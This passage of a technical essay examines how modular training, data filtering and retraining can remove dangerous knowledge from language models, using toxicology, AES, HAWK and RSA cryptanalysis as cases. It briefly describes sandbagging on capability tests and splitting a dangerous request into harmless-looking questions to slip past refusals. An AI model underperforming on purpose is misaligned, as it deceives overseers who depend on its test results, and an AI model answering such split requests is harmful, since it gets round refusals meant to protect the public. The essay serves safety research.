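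Absorption only works if the module is active when the model trains on the unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix, where one expert per layer handles each piece of text. Unlabelled stories about forests went to the general expert, which learned them.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes absorption. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish. After ablation, the SGTM model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the two numbers leakage:

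965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns from every token that the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more, which suggests that larger ones may leak less. But Spanish is an easy case because it shares few words with English, whereas toxicology shares most of its vocabulary with medicine and chemistry.

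Shilov and colleagues also compared the size of the updates that different text would cause, to see where learning occurred. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, as expected if absorption occurs. The evidence from the other weights was weaker, because English and Spanish text changed them by similar amounts. The researchers suspect that the direction of an update matters as well as its size.

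Roland and colleagues tested absorption on the realistic subjects with a 400-million-parameter model and hid the labels of half the training text. Whenever a batch had no label, the program activated and updated the core and all four modules. The filtered model and the LoRA model had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so they learned from the dangerous papers in it. With all modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both alternatives. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 of filtering. To get these results, the researchers had to shrink each module to 1.25% of the width of an ordinary MLP layer, compared with 10% in the main experiment, so a developer also has to plan for missing labels before training.

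In their virology experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 different tokens. The lasting increase in loss on biology text related to weapons was 0.182 across all tokens and 0.171 when those 20 were excluded, so nearly all of the effect remained on tokens they had never routed.

In another experiment, they trained a model of 303 million parameters and routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers that pass between its layers. Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona were among the tokens most closely associated with that number, although only "California" had been routed to it.

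### Missed examples and missing categories

These results are good for a developer with imperfect labels. If half of the virology papers are unlabelled, the virology module can still learn much of their content.

But in each of these experiments, someone had specified the subject. Half of the virology papers had a virology label, four fifths of the Spanish text had a Spanish label, and Cloud and colleagues chose the 20 tokens because they relate to virology. The module learned features from the labelled examples, and the unlabelled examples could use those features too.

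There is no module for toxicology papers. The virology module might help with terms the two subjects share, such as "cell" or "antibodies", and learn a little toxicology as a result. But nothing in particular would lead it to develop features for lethal doses or organ damage, so the core would have to learn those.

The toxicology papers are also mislabelled, which is worse than being unlabelled. In the half-labelled experiment, every module was active for unlabelled text. But the standard version of GRAM treats toxicology papers as general text, for which the modules are usually off, so there is little opportunity for absorption. A developer could make absorption more likely by treating doubtful documents as unlabelled, as Shilov and colleagues did with 90% of the Wikipedia articles outside biology.

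The California result is the best evidence that absorption can extend beyond what was labelled, but Oregon is closely related to California. *Selective modularity* lists as an open question whether absorption also applies to features that seem qualitatively different. Very broad absorption would also be a problem, because if the virology module absorbed enough biology to include part of toxicology, ablating it would probably also remove biology that ordinary users need.

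Cloud, Shilov, Roland and their colleagues report no experiment that directly tests an unlisted category. Such a test would involve picking a subject after training, switching off every module, and comparing the result with a model that has a module for that subject and a model never trained on it. Until somebody does this, the expectation that unlisted abilities stay in the core rests on how the training works and on the average for the 44 story topics, though it seems unwise to me to count on a different result.

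### Abilities entangled with useful ones

Putting a category on the list does not guarantee that a module can isolate it. *Selective modularity* calls capabilities entangled when learning one is intrinsically linked to learning another. Its example is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. When researchers train one only on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, the code it learns also works well for the digits from 5 to 9, so leaving out the data for those digits does not prevent the ability.

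Cloud and colleagues separated two groups of digits by training an autoencoder on all ten while routing 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. They also added a penalty that encourages the halves to specialise. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

So training can sometimes separate abilities that would otherwise develop together, at least in a very simple network. But the researchers needed to know before training which digits belonged in which half. An ability that nobody listed beforehand can share any useful features with other abilities, so by the time somebody discovers it, it may be more entangled with them than it would have been with its own module.

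Code-breaking is a much harder case than handwritten digits. A developer who listed it as a category would have to decide whether its module should include, for example, papers on factoring large numbers. Including them would deny some number theory to a mathematics student without special access, while excluding them would leave the knowledge in the core, where a code-breaker can use it. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it, and argue only that gradient routing could make the trade-off less severe.

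### Dangers made of harmless parts

Some requests are dangerous only in combination. Wybitul gives the example of someone who wants to modify a virus so that it avoids the immune system. A model would probably refuse to explain how, but the person could instead ask a series of ordinary questions, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask the same thing.

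In a modular model, some of the answers to such a series of questions may come from the virology module and others from the core. The developer does not need to remove all of them. If one essential part is in a module and the user cannot easily find it elsewhere, switching off that module may be enough. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls the ingredients of certain weapons as well as the weapons themselves, as evidence that experts can sometimes identify such parts in advance. He also concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down into concepts that harmless uses also need, which would leave no good candidate for a module.

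One answer is to draw the categories widely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to a general-purpose model. A similarly wide category for harmful chemicals might have covered toxicology before anybody singled it out. The same approach looks much less attractive for code-breaking, because a category wide enough to cover its component skills would include a lot of mathematics and programming, which are among the main uses of these models.

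### Would many narrow categories help?

The opposite approach is to list many narrow subjects and hope that the next dangerous one is among them. Roland and colleagues tested whether GRAM can handle a longer list by training models on the children's stories with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 modules. They kept the total amount of training constant, and the topics with modules together always made up 20% of the text, so each module had less to learn from as the list grew.

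The extra modules did not damage the rest of the model. The compute ratio stayed at around 0.88 on general stories and between about 0.89 and 0.91 on retained topics. Removal became somewhat weaker as the number of modules grew, with the ratio on removed topics rising within a range of 0.65 to 0.74. After fine-tuning on the removed topics, the range was 0.71 to 0.84, and the upper end of that range is not far below the ratio on retained topics.

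The researchers attribute the weaker removal to the smaller amount of text per topic. This could be a problem for dangerous subjects, because text on them is already scarce. In the 800-million-parameter model, twenty modules would have had 8 million tokens each, a fifth of what each of the four modules had. Module size also matters. Nardo warns that if the reserved part of a network is too small for the dangerous knowledge, the model will store some of it elsewhere.

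This experiment comes close to providing the missing test of an unlisted category. Each longer list contains all the topics of the shorter ones, so the fifth topic alphabetically has a module in the second model but not in the first. Comparing the two models on that topic, with every module switched off, would show how much protection the extra module gives, but Roland and colleagues report only averages over groups of topics.

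Twenty modules would help with toxicology if one of them happened to cover it, or a neighbouring subject that included most of the same papers. The developer would not need to recognise toxicology as dangerous beforehand. A finer division by subject does not solve the problem for code-breaking, because the developer would still have to switch off several widely used subjects at once.

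## How a dangerous ability comes to light after training

A dangerous ability may be discovered late for four reasons. It may have been in the finished weights all along, but earlier tests were too weak to reveal it. It may have grown out of general progress in reasoning and coding. Someone may have added it after training, with tools, fine-tuning or more running time. Or the model may be unchanged, but facts it already contained have become dangerous because of events elsewhere. Real cases often mix these causes, but the distinction matters because a module chosen in advance could have held only some of these abilities.

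### Abilities that better testing draws out

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. An attack on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) shows how much can depend on it. AES is the most widely used cipher in which both parties share one key. One version, AES-128, scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best known attack on the seven-round version.

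At first the model would not work on the problem. Its early runs ended with messages that AES was too well studied to yield anything. The researcher replied that models tend to think the task is impossible and need a good amount of prompting. After that one message, the model rewrote its own harness (the program that hands out tasks and runs tools) to search for new ideas, and it found some that helped against six rounds of AES. The researcher then asked for seven rounds and sent three more short messages, none containing any cryptography. The model had the main idea three days later.

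Earlier attacks of this type store intermediate results in a huge table and look up candidates in it. At one stage the attacker has to try 256 values of an unknown quantity. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker doesn't have to try them. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It remains impractical because the attacker would need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

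The weights were the same in the first run and the last. A tester who had stopped after the early runs would have recorded that the model could not do original work on AES. But this is a single case, and nobody ran the model for as long without the encouragement, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra time.

When better testing reveals a knowledge hazard such as toxicology, a module could have held that knowledge, and the mistake was leaving it off the list of topics assigned to modules. For the AES attack, a module could have held only part of what the model needed. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on cryptography papers, so a similar module could have held the earlier attacks that the model built on. But the model went beyond those attacks by using mathematics, which belongs to the core.

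### Abilities that come with general progress

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's overall loss falls smoothly as developers add data, parameters and compute, but a particular ability can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

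Some of this abruptness comes from tasks that succeed only if every step does. Suppose a task has k steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability

P = pᵏ.

If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising a model's success rate on each step from 60% to 95% raises its chance of completing the task from about 0.6% to about 60%. A developer who tracked only completed tasks would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump, even though the model had improved steadily at the individual steps.

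Cyberattacks have this structure, since an attacker must find a vulnerability and then build an exploit, a working method of using it, often by chaining several flaws together. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic repeated an old experiment on its new model, Mythos Preview. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in Firefox into exploits and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more attempts. Only a month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

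Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching vulnerabilities. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, calls the model a major advance in exploit development. Neither outside evaluation shows what caused the improvement, and the main evidence for that is Anthropic's own account. "Not explicitly" also rules out little, because a model trained to write and repair code has practised much of what an attacker does.

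One of the bugs shows why the explanation is plausible. The operating system OpenBSD numbers the bytes it sends over a network with 32-bit integers, and decides which of two numbers, a and b, comes first by checking whether a − b is negative. The check works as long as the numbers are within 2³¹ of each other. Mythos Preview found that the program never checked where one range of numbers began, so an attacker could choose a starting point about 2³¹ away from the real ones and make the subtraction overflow. The program would then treat that point as both lower than one number and higher than another, follow a path its programmers thought impossible, and crash. Finding this 27-year-old bug took careful reading of the program and some arithmetic, and fixing it would take the same skills.

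A module could not have held much of this, because general skill in reading and writing code stays in the core even when cybersecurity is on the list, as it was in Roland and colleagues' experiment.

### Abilities added by tools, time and further training

A finished model can do more when somebody gives it software, documents and several days to work. An AI-assisted attack on HAWK depended on all three. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition for new standards. Leiden University, whose researchers helped design HAWK, described the attack in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

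According to Anthropic, one of its researchers, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, ran several copies of Mythos Preview together. The copies had mathematical software and access to published research, and the researcher mostly advised them on matters such as how to keep track of ideas. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Of the two copies that examined the decisive idea, one dismissed it as infeasible and the other made it work, so a test with only one copy could easily have failed.

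HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The model found a hidden symmetry, a way of mapping the grid onto itself, that shortens the search for the secret key. For the smallest version of the scheme, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

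Repetition also adds ability, at least in the practical sense. If one run finds a certain flaw with probability q, then n independent runs find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Anthropic found the OpenBSD bug in a search of about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. If each run has a 0.1% chance of success, ten runs have a 1% chance of at least one success and a thousand have a 63% chance. This calculation is only a rough guide to that search, because Carlini and colleagues pointed their runs at different files. But it shows how a developer could test a model ten times, find nothing, and release it to customers who will run it a thousand times.

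Human experts can also be part of what is added to a model. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two findings on RSA, a widely used cryptographic system whose security depends on how hard it is to factor a large number into two primes. AI agents made the findings under human guidance. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, names two outside cryptographers who worked on the project, Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé.

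The first finding concerns forged signatures. In the textbook form of RSA, the owner of a secret exponent d signs a message m by computing mᵈ modulo N. Since

(m₁m₂)ᵈ = m₁ᵈ · m₂ᵈ (mod N),

anyone who has signatures on m₁ and m₂ can multiply them to get a valid signature on m₁m₂. Many standards block such shortcuts with padding, fixed data that fills each message out to a set size before the owner signs it. DeepMind found that padding gives no protection once an attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. On a 1,024-bit test key from an earlier academic study, the agents' program got the same result as that study with 3.5 times less computing time. It used less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to crack the key itself. For attackers who control only 32 bytes, DeepMind estimates an improvement of about 1,600 times over the best earlier method, though this is a calculation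 and not a measurement.

The other finding concerns attacks on many keys of the same length. An attacker can share one large preparatory computation among them, and the new method cuts the average cost of cracking each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of about 30. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. WATTBA does not state what the research cost, and presents it as a study of an outdated standard, not as a safety test before a model's release. Because experienced cryptographers were involved, the result is weak evidence of what the agents would have found for an ordinary user.

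A module cannot hold information that the model first reads after training. It could hold background knowledge that the work requires, but the HAWK agents could look up the literature during the run, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Switching off a module would therefore achieve little unless the developer also limited what the model could read. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights, and a developer who does it can at least choose where in the model the new learning goes.

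### Known facts that become dangerous

Before the attack on HAWK, mathematicians had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry in a lattice like HAWK's could use it for an attack, but they had not established whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. A model trained on that proof contained harmless theory. Once Mythos Preview had found the symmetry, the same theory could be used to attack a real scheme, even though the older model's weights had not changed. No harm followed because nobody had deployed HAWK, but the same could happen with a system in use.

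In September 2026, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described a forgery technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys. A model finished that summer could have explained how RSA signatures work, which is textbook knowledge. From September, somebody could combine that knowledge with the new technique.

Software updates cause smaller changes of this kind all the time. When a vendor repairs a vulnerability, the repair makes the flaw public, and computers without the update are exposed. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn such known flaws into exploits. The danger can also shrink. For example, an attack on 1,024-bit keys matters less as more systems stop using them.

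A module is more likely to work here than with general progress if its category is defined by subject rather than by a judgement about danger. The archive headings that Roland and colleagues used, though they look crude, would have sent a theoretical paper on lattices to the cybersecurity module if the archive had filed it under cryptography, whereas a labeller looking only for dangerous papers would have left it in the core.

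### Why tests miss abilities

Safety tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already listed, so, like safety modules, they can miss dangers nobody has listed. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a recent framework for testing dangerous capabilities, uses one procedure to measure what a model knows about a hazardous domain, how well it resists a persistent attacker, and how usable its harmful answers are. Testers add a domain by supplying four sets of material, so the framework covers only the domains people add, as its designers acknowledge. They tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology and three on cybersecurity, but excluded long autonomous tasks like the HAWK attack.

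A test may cover the right subject and still miss a dangerous ability within it. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, it already knew that the model could find programming errors in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use for encryption. In July the company announced that the model could also find flaws in the cryptographic algorithms themselves. Anthropic's account of that work mentions no earlier test for this skill. The ability was probably present before there was a standard way to look for it, since Anthropic's researchers helped build CryptanalysisBench so that others could measure it.

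Elicitation can also fall short for more ordinary reasons than the refusal to work on AES. The answer to a four-option multiple-choice question is weak evidence of what a team of agents could do in 60 hours. A developer cannot spend $100,000 testing for every conceivable danger, or easily check everything a test finds. The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct.

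Old tests also become less useful. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview solved most of their existing benchmarks, and noted that a model might pass a test on known vulnerabilities by remembering the answers. They therefore tested it on finding undiscovered bugs, which cannot have been in the training data. Finding such bugs is much stronger evidence of ability, but this evidence comes late because testers have to wait for the model to find something new.

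A model can also perform below its ability. If it has learned to refuse dangerous questions, a tester may mistake the refusal for ignorance. Run-time filters cause the same confusion when they discard a request without an explanation. Jin and colleagues count these silent failures separately from refusals, and the rate reached 78.6% for one service. A model might also answer badly on purpose when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester cannot distinguish this from real inability by the score alone. Fine-tuning on a few good answers could help, as a relearning test does, because the ability was probably there already if a little training produces a large improvement.

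Scores can also be too high. Jin and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it scored responses 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than three human experts did. They therefore use it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. A developer cannot use a ranking to determine whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

### When the discovery is made

A developer has the most options when it finds the ability before release, as happened with Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building complete attacks worried them most in internal testing and was a primary reason for giving it only to selected partners at first. OpenAI likewise announced, before the broad release of its Astra model, that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold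 for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would initially limit the strongest of these capabilities to trusted testers. Both companies were watching for cyber abilities, so their testing succeeded, but it found the abilities too late to isolate them in a module.

The most serious cryptographic discoveries so far, the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on December 5, 2026, also came before release. The two companies found them separately, reported them to the US government and have not published their methods, the cost or the exact dates. Both say they test models' cryptographic capabilities before release, so by then they were looking for such capabilities. Three days before the disclosure, American security agencies had said that the discoveries affect some systems in current use but pose no "immediate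 and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

These weaknesses are separate from the results in four papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published the same week. One of the papers gives new methods for attacking two current standards with a quantum computer, while the other three support the security of such systems (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

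If a developer finds a dangerous ability before release, it can still retrain the model, try to make the model unlearn the ability, restrict access or abandon the release. But the company may already be using the model internally. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to their internal models as well as their commercial ones, which suggests that they take the risks of internal use seriously.

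If the model is already available through the company's servers, some users may have found the ability first. The HAWK attack is an example, although only selected organisations had access to the model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on July 28. The company still controls every official copy of the model in such a case. It can change the service for all users at once by replacing the weights, adding a run-time filter or closing accounts, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given.

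Once the weights are public, the developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone install it. People who have the old weights can run them without filters or fine-tune them, and they may discover a dangerous ability and tell no one. Knowledge that the developer removed before publication stays hard to recover, which is the strongest reason to use modules or data filtering for such models. Neither method helps with an ability that nobody had thought of by then.

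The remaining defence is to make the ability less useful, which is at least possible for code-breaking. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule, and the US government wants others to move faster too. Toxicology has no equivalent defence, because people cannot replace the parts of the body that a poison attacks.

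## Retraining with the new category included

The most thorough response to a late discovery is to train the model again. The developer can start a new run from scratch, with the dangerous text either left out or routed to a module of its own. It can restart from weights saved partway through the old run and repeat only the rest. Or it can keep the finished model and train an extra module onto it. Each option takes less computation than the one before but removes less of the dangerous capability.

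### A complete new run

To cover toxicology, the developer labels the toxicology papers, adds a fifth module and trains a new model from random weights. This gives it the model it would have had if it had listed the subject before the original training. Leaving the papers out altogether is simpler, but would make the new model less useful to people who check medicines for safety.

A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

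C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. By this estimate, each of the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. A model with 100 times the parameters and 20 times the text would take 2,000 times as many. Roland and colleagues call a separate frontier model for each profile prohibitively costly, and Anthropic uses the same word, but neither gives a price or a duration. It is therefore easiest to count in runs.

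With k categories that can each be on or off, there are 2ᵏ capability profiles. Filtering needs one training run per profile, while GRAM needs one run for all of them. Adding toxicology as a fifth category raises the number of profiles from 16 to 32. A developer with 16 filtered models would need 16 more runs, one for each old profile with toxicology left out. The old models all learned toxicology, so they can still serve users allowed to have it. A developer using GRAM would need only one more run, but it would cost as much as the original. Reusing the four existing modules would probably save nothing, since they learned to work with the old core.

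Pretraining is not the whole bill. The developer has to repeat instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on the new weights, and then test the result. If one round of post-training is enough for all n profiles, which nobody has shown, the cost with GRAM is

C_train + C_post + n · C_test.

Suppose, hypothetically, that pretraining costs 100 units, post-training 20, and testing one profile 5. The new GRAM model with 32 profiles would cost 100 + 20 + (32 × 5) = 280 units, more than half of it for testing. The 16 extra filtered models would cost 16 × (100 + 20 + 5) = 2,000 units. A developer could save money by testing only some combinations of modules, but would have to trust that the rest behave as expected.

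A new run also takes time, during which the old model still has the dangerous ability and testers may find others. If they find one every four months on average, and a new model takes six months to train and test, they will have found another one or two by the time it is ready. Anthropic's frequent changes to its own list of thresholds suggest this is a realistic worry. A developer that started a new run after every discovery might never catch up. It would do better to collect the discoveries and add the new categories to the next model it already planned to train. The extra cost of a category is then small, but the wait may be long, and the old model needs some other safeguard in the meantime.

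### Going back to a checkpoint

Developers regularly save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. They usually do this to run experiments and to be able to resume after a failure, according to *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025). If a checkpoint was saved before training reached the dangerous text, a developer could also restart from it instead of repeating the whole run.

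For a subject like toxicology, there is unlikely to be such a checkpoint. If one document in 400 concerned toxicology and the documents came in random order, the chance that the first 2,000 documents contained none would be

(1 − 1/400)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

Two thousand documents are a negligible part of a training run of billions of tokens. A clean checkpoint would hardly be better than random weights.

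Retraining is more practical when a model is trained in stages. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of specialist material. Repeating only the last stage would take about 9% of the compute of the full run. But the web text also contained plenty of biology. Their stricter filter, a list of keywords, flagged 8.4% of the documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second.

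A developer could still return to a partly contaminated checkpoint and filter the remaining training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how well this works, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters and varied when filtering began. Filtering only towards the end was far less effective than filtering throughout, and they describe the difference as exponential. The developer therefore most needs to repeat the early part of the run, which returning to a checkpoint is meant to preserve.

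Keeping the early part may not protect general ability either. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety-related text entered a 600-billion-token run. Models that received it earlier showed no obvious loss of ability and seemed slightly better. This evidence is only indirect, because adding safety text differs from removing a subject.

Rezaei and colleagues use checkpoints in a cheaper way. They fine-tune an old checkpoint with weights θ₀ on the unwanted documents, which gives new weights θ₁. The difference between the two is an estimate of what those documents do to a model, and they subtract it from the finished weights θ:

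θ_new = θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀),

where α sets the size of the correction. The method could still work when the checkpoint was hundreds of billions of tokens older than the documents. However, this is a form of unlearning, and their targets entered late in training. In one benchmark they were facts about invented authors, which is a much narrower target than a scientific subject scattered through the whole run.

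### Adding a module to the finished model

The option that takes the least compute is to attach a toxicology module to the existing model and train it on the toxicology papers. This adds one more term, m₆E₆(h_in), to the sum that each modified layer computes. To deny toxicology to a user, the developer sets m₆ to 0, which removes the new term. If the developer froze the other weights while training the module, this leaves exactly the old model, including all the toxicology in its core. If the developer trained the other weights too, the training would mostly have made the core better at toxicology.

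Absorption would keep the new module from learning much, because the core already holds the features that the module was supposed to build.

The LoRA adapters in Roland and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem because the core beneath them had trained only on filtered text. Adding a module can therefore work for knowledge the core lacks, such as an attack published after training ends. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could deliberately give the public a filtered model and train the dual-use text back in for trusted users. Since filtering has most of its effect early in training, they expect adding the text back to be fairly efficient for a developer, though still expensive for an attacker. But for toxicology, the developer would first need a filtered core, which takes a new training run.

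### Retraining one part of a system

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes an older way to avoid repeating a whole training run. Its method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), lets companies delete a person's data from a trained system on request. The company divides the data into shards and trains an independent model on each, and the models vote on every answer. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, saving the weights before each new slice. To delete a record, the company finds the shard that holds it and retrains that shard's model without the record, starting from the last weights saved before the model trained on it.

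The deletion is exact because the retrained model has never seen the deleted record. Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, handling 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy (the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses) fell by more than 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points.

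Language models are a poor fit for this design. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) explains that with n shards, a single deletion takes about 1/n as much compute as full retraining, but every query takes n times as much because all n models have to answer it. Each model also learns from less text, and *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the system loses whatever it could have learned by combining text from different shards. A language model depends heavily on such combinations. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that methods of this type are rarely practical for modern language models, since they need special training pipelines and much more storage. Later researchers have reduced the overhead with adapters and better ways of dividing the data, but *SoK* (2026) finds that the basic conflict between overhead and scale remains.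 According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), the existing versions for language models mostly cover training after pretraining, whereas the toxicology papers were in the pretraining data.

A dangerous subject also differs from one person's record in a way that matters more than any of this. If m unwanted documents are spread at random over S shards, the expected number of shards that contain at least one of them is

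S(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵐ).

With 20 shards, removing eight documents affects about 7 shards, and removing 100 affects nearly all 20. Toxicology has many thousands of papers, so the developer would have to retrain every shard, usually from its first slice. Bourtoule and colleagues describe a version of SISA that groups together the data people are most likely to withdraw. A developer could likewise have put all the toxicology papers in one shard, but only if it had expected to remove them, so SISA has the same weakness as modules.

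### What never learning a subject achieves

Retraining is worth the cost only if leaving a subject out of the training data removes it from the model. The best evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues' work on biological threats. They used a language model to extract blocklist keywords from 24,453 biology papers, and more than 90% of documents passed the keyword check. In the second version of their filter, a classifier reviewed flagged documents only in the final stage of training, and it used less than 1% of the training run's compute.

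The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. When they had to answer questions about biological threats without seeing a list of options, they did no better than chance. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text.

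The filtered models' resistance to deliberate fine-tuning is high compared with other safeguards but modest in absolute terms, since the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing time. The benchmark they used and its companion datasets cost more than $200,000 to create, and actually dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

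Anthropic's own study gives weaker support. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which makes it the closest test to the toxicology example. Their chosen classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 out of 1, a measure that falls both when a classifier misses harmful documents and when it flags harmless ones. After filtering, accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed

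(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. There was no significant loss on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology.

The filtered model kept two thirds of a small advantage, so this filter reduced the knowledge without removing it. The F1 score may also overstate the classifier's accuracy, because Chen and colleagues measured it on documents that a language model had written for the test. When they added a second classifier with an even higher score on those documents, the filtered model did slightly better on weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They describe the model only as medium-sized, and they did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

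Rathi and Radford's follow-up suggests that finer filtering works better. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a harmless article may contain one medical paragraph. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical licensing questions, and it got slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at other subjects. Restoring its medical knowledge also took much more fine-tuning than restoring that of a model treated with unlearning.

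Filtering looks far weaker in Roland and colleagues' experiments than in Rathi and Radford's, with a compute ratio of 0.42 on removed subjects even at 5 billion parameters. However, the two studies used different measures and different filters. Roland and colleagues withheld particular collections of papers and probably left some virology in the general web text, whereas Rathi and Radford searched all of the text for medicine. A developer who retrains because of toxicology should probably search all of the text for it too.

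The larger the filtered model, the worse it was at medicine relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. They note that GPT-2 learned some French from fragments in English documents. Their classifier made errors, and even a small increase in its error rate made filtering noticeably less effective. A stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier, but the model then learned everything else somewhat less well.

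A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even if that subject was filtered out of its training data. After training on examples of refusals, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. But filtered models had trouble distinguishing branches of medicine. A developer could therefore train the model to refuse the whole subject, but might struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch while answering those about another.

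### Supplying the missing knowledge

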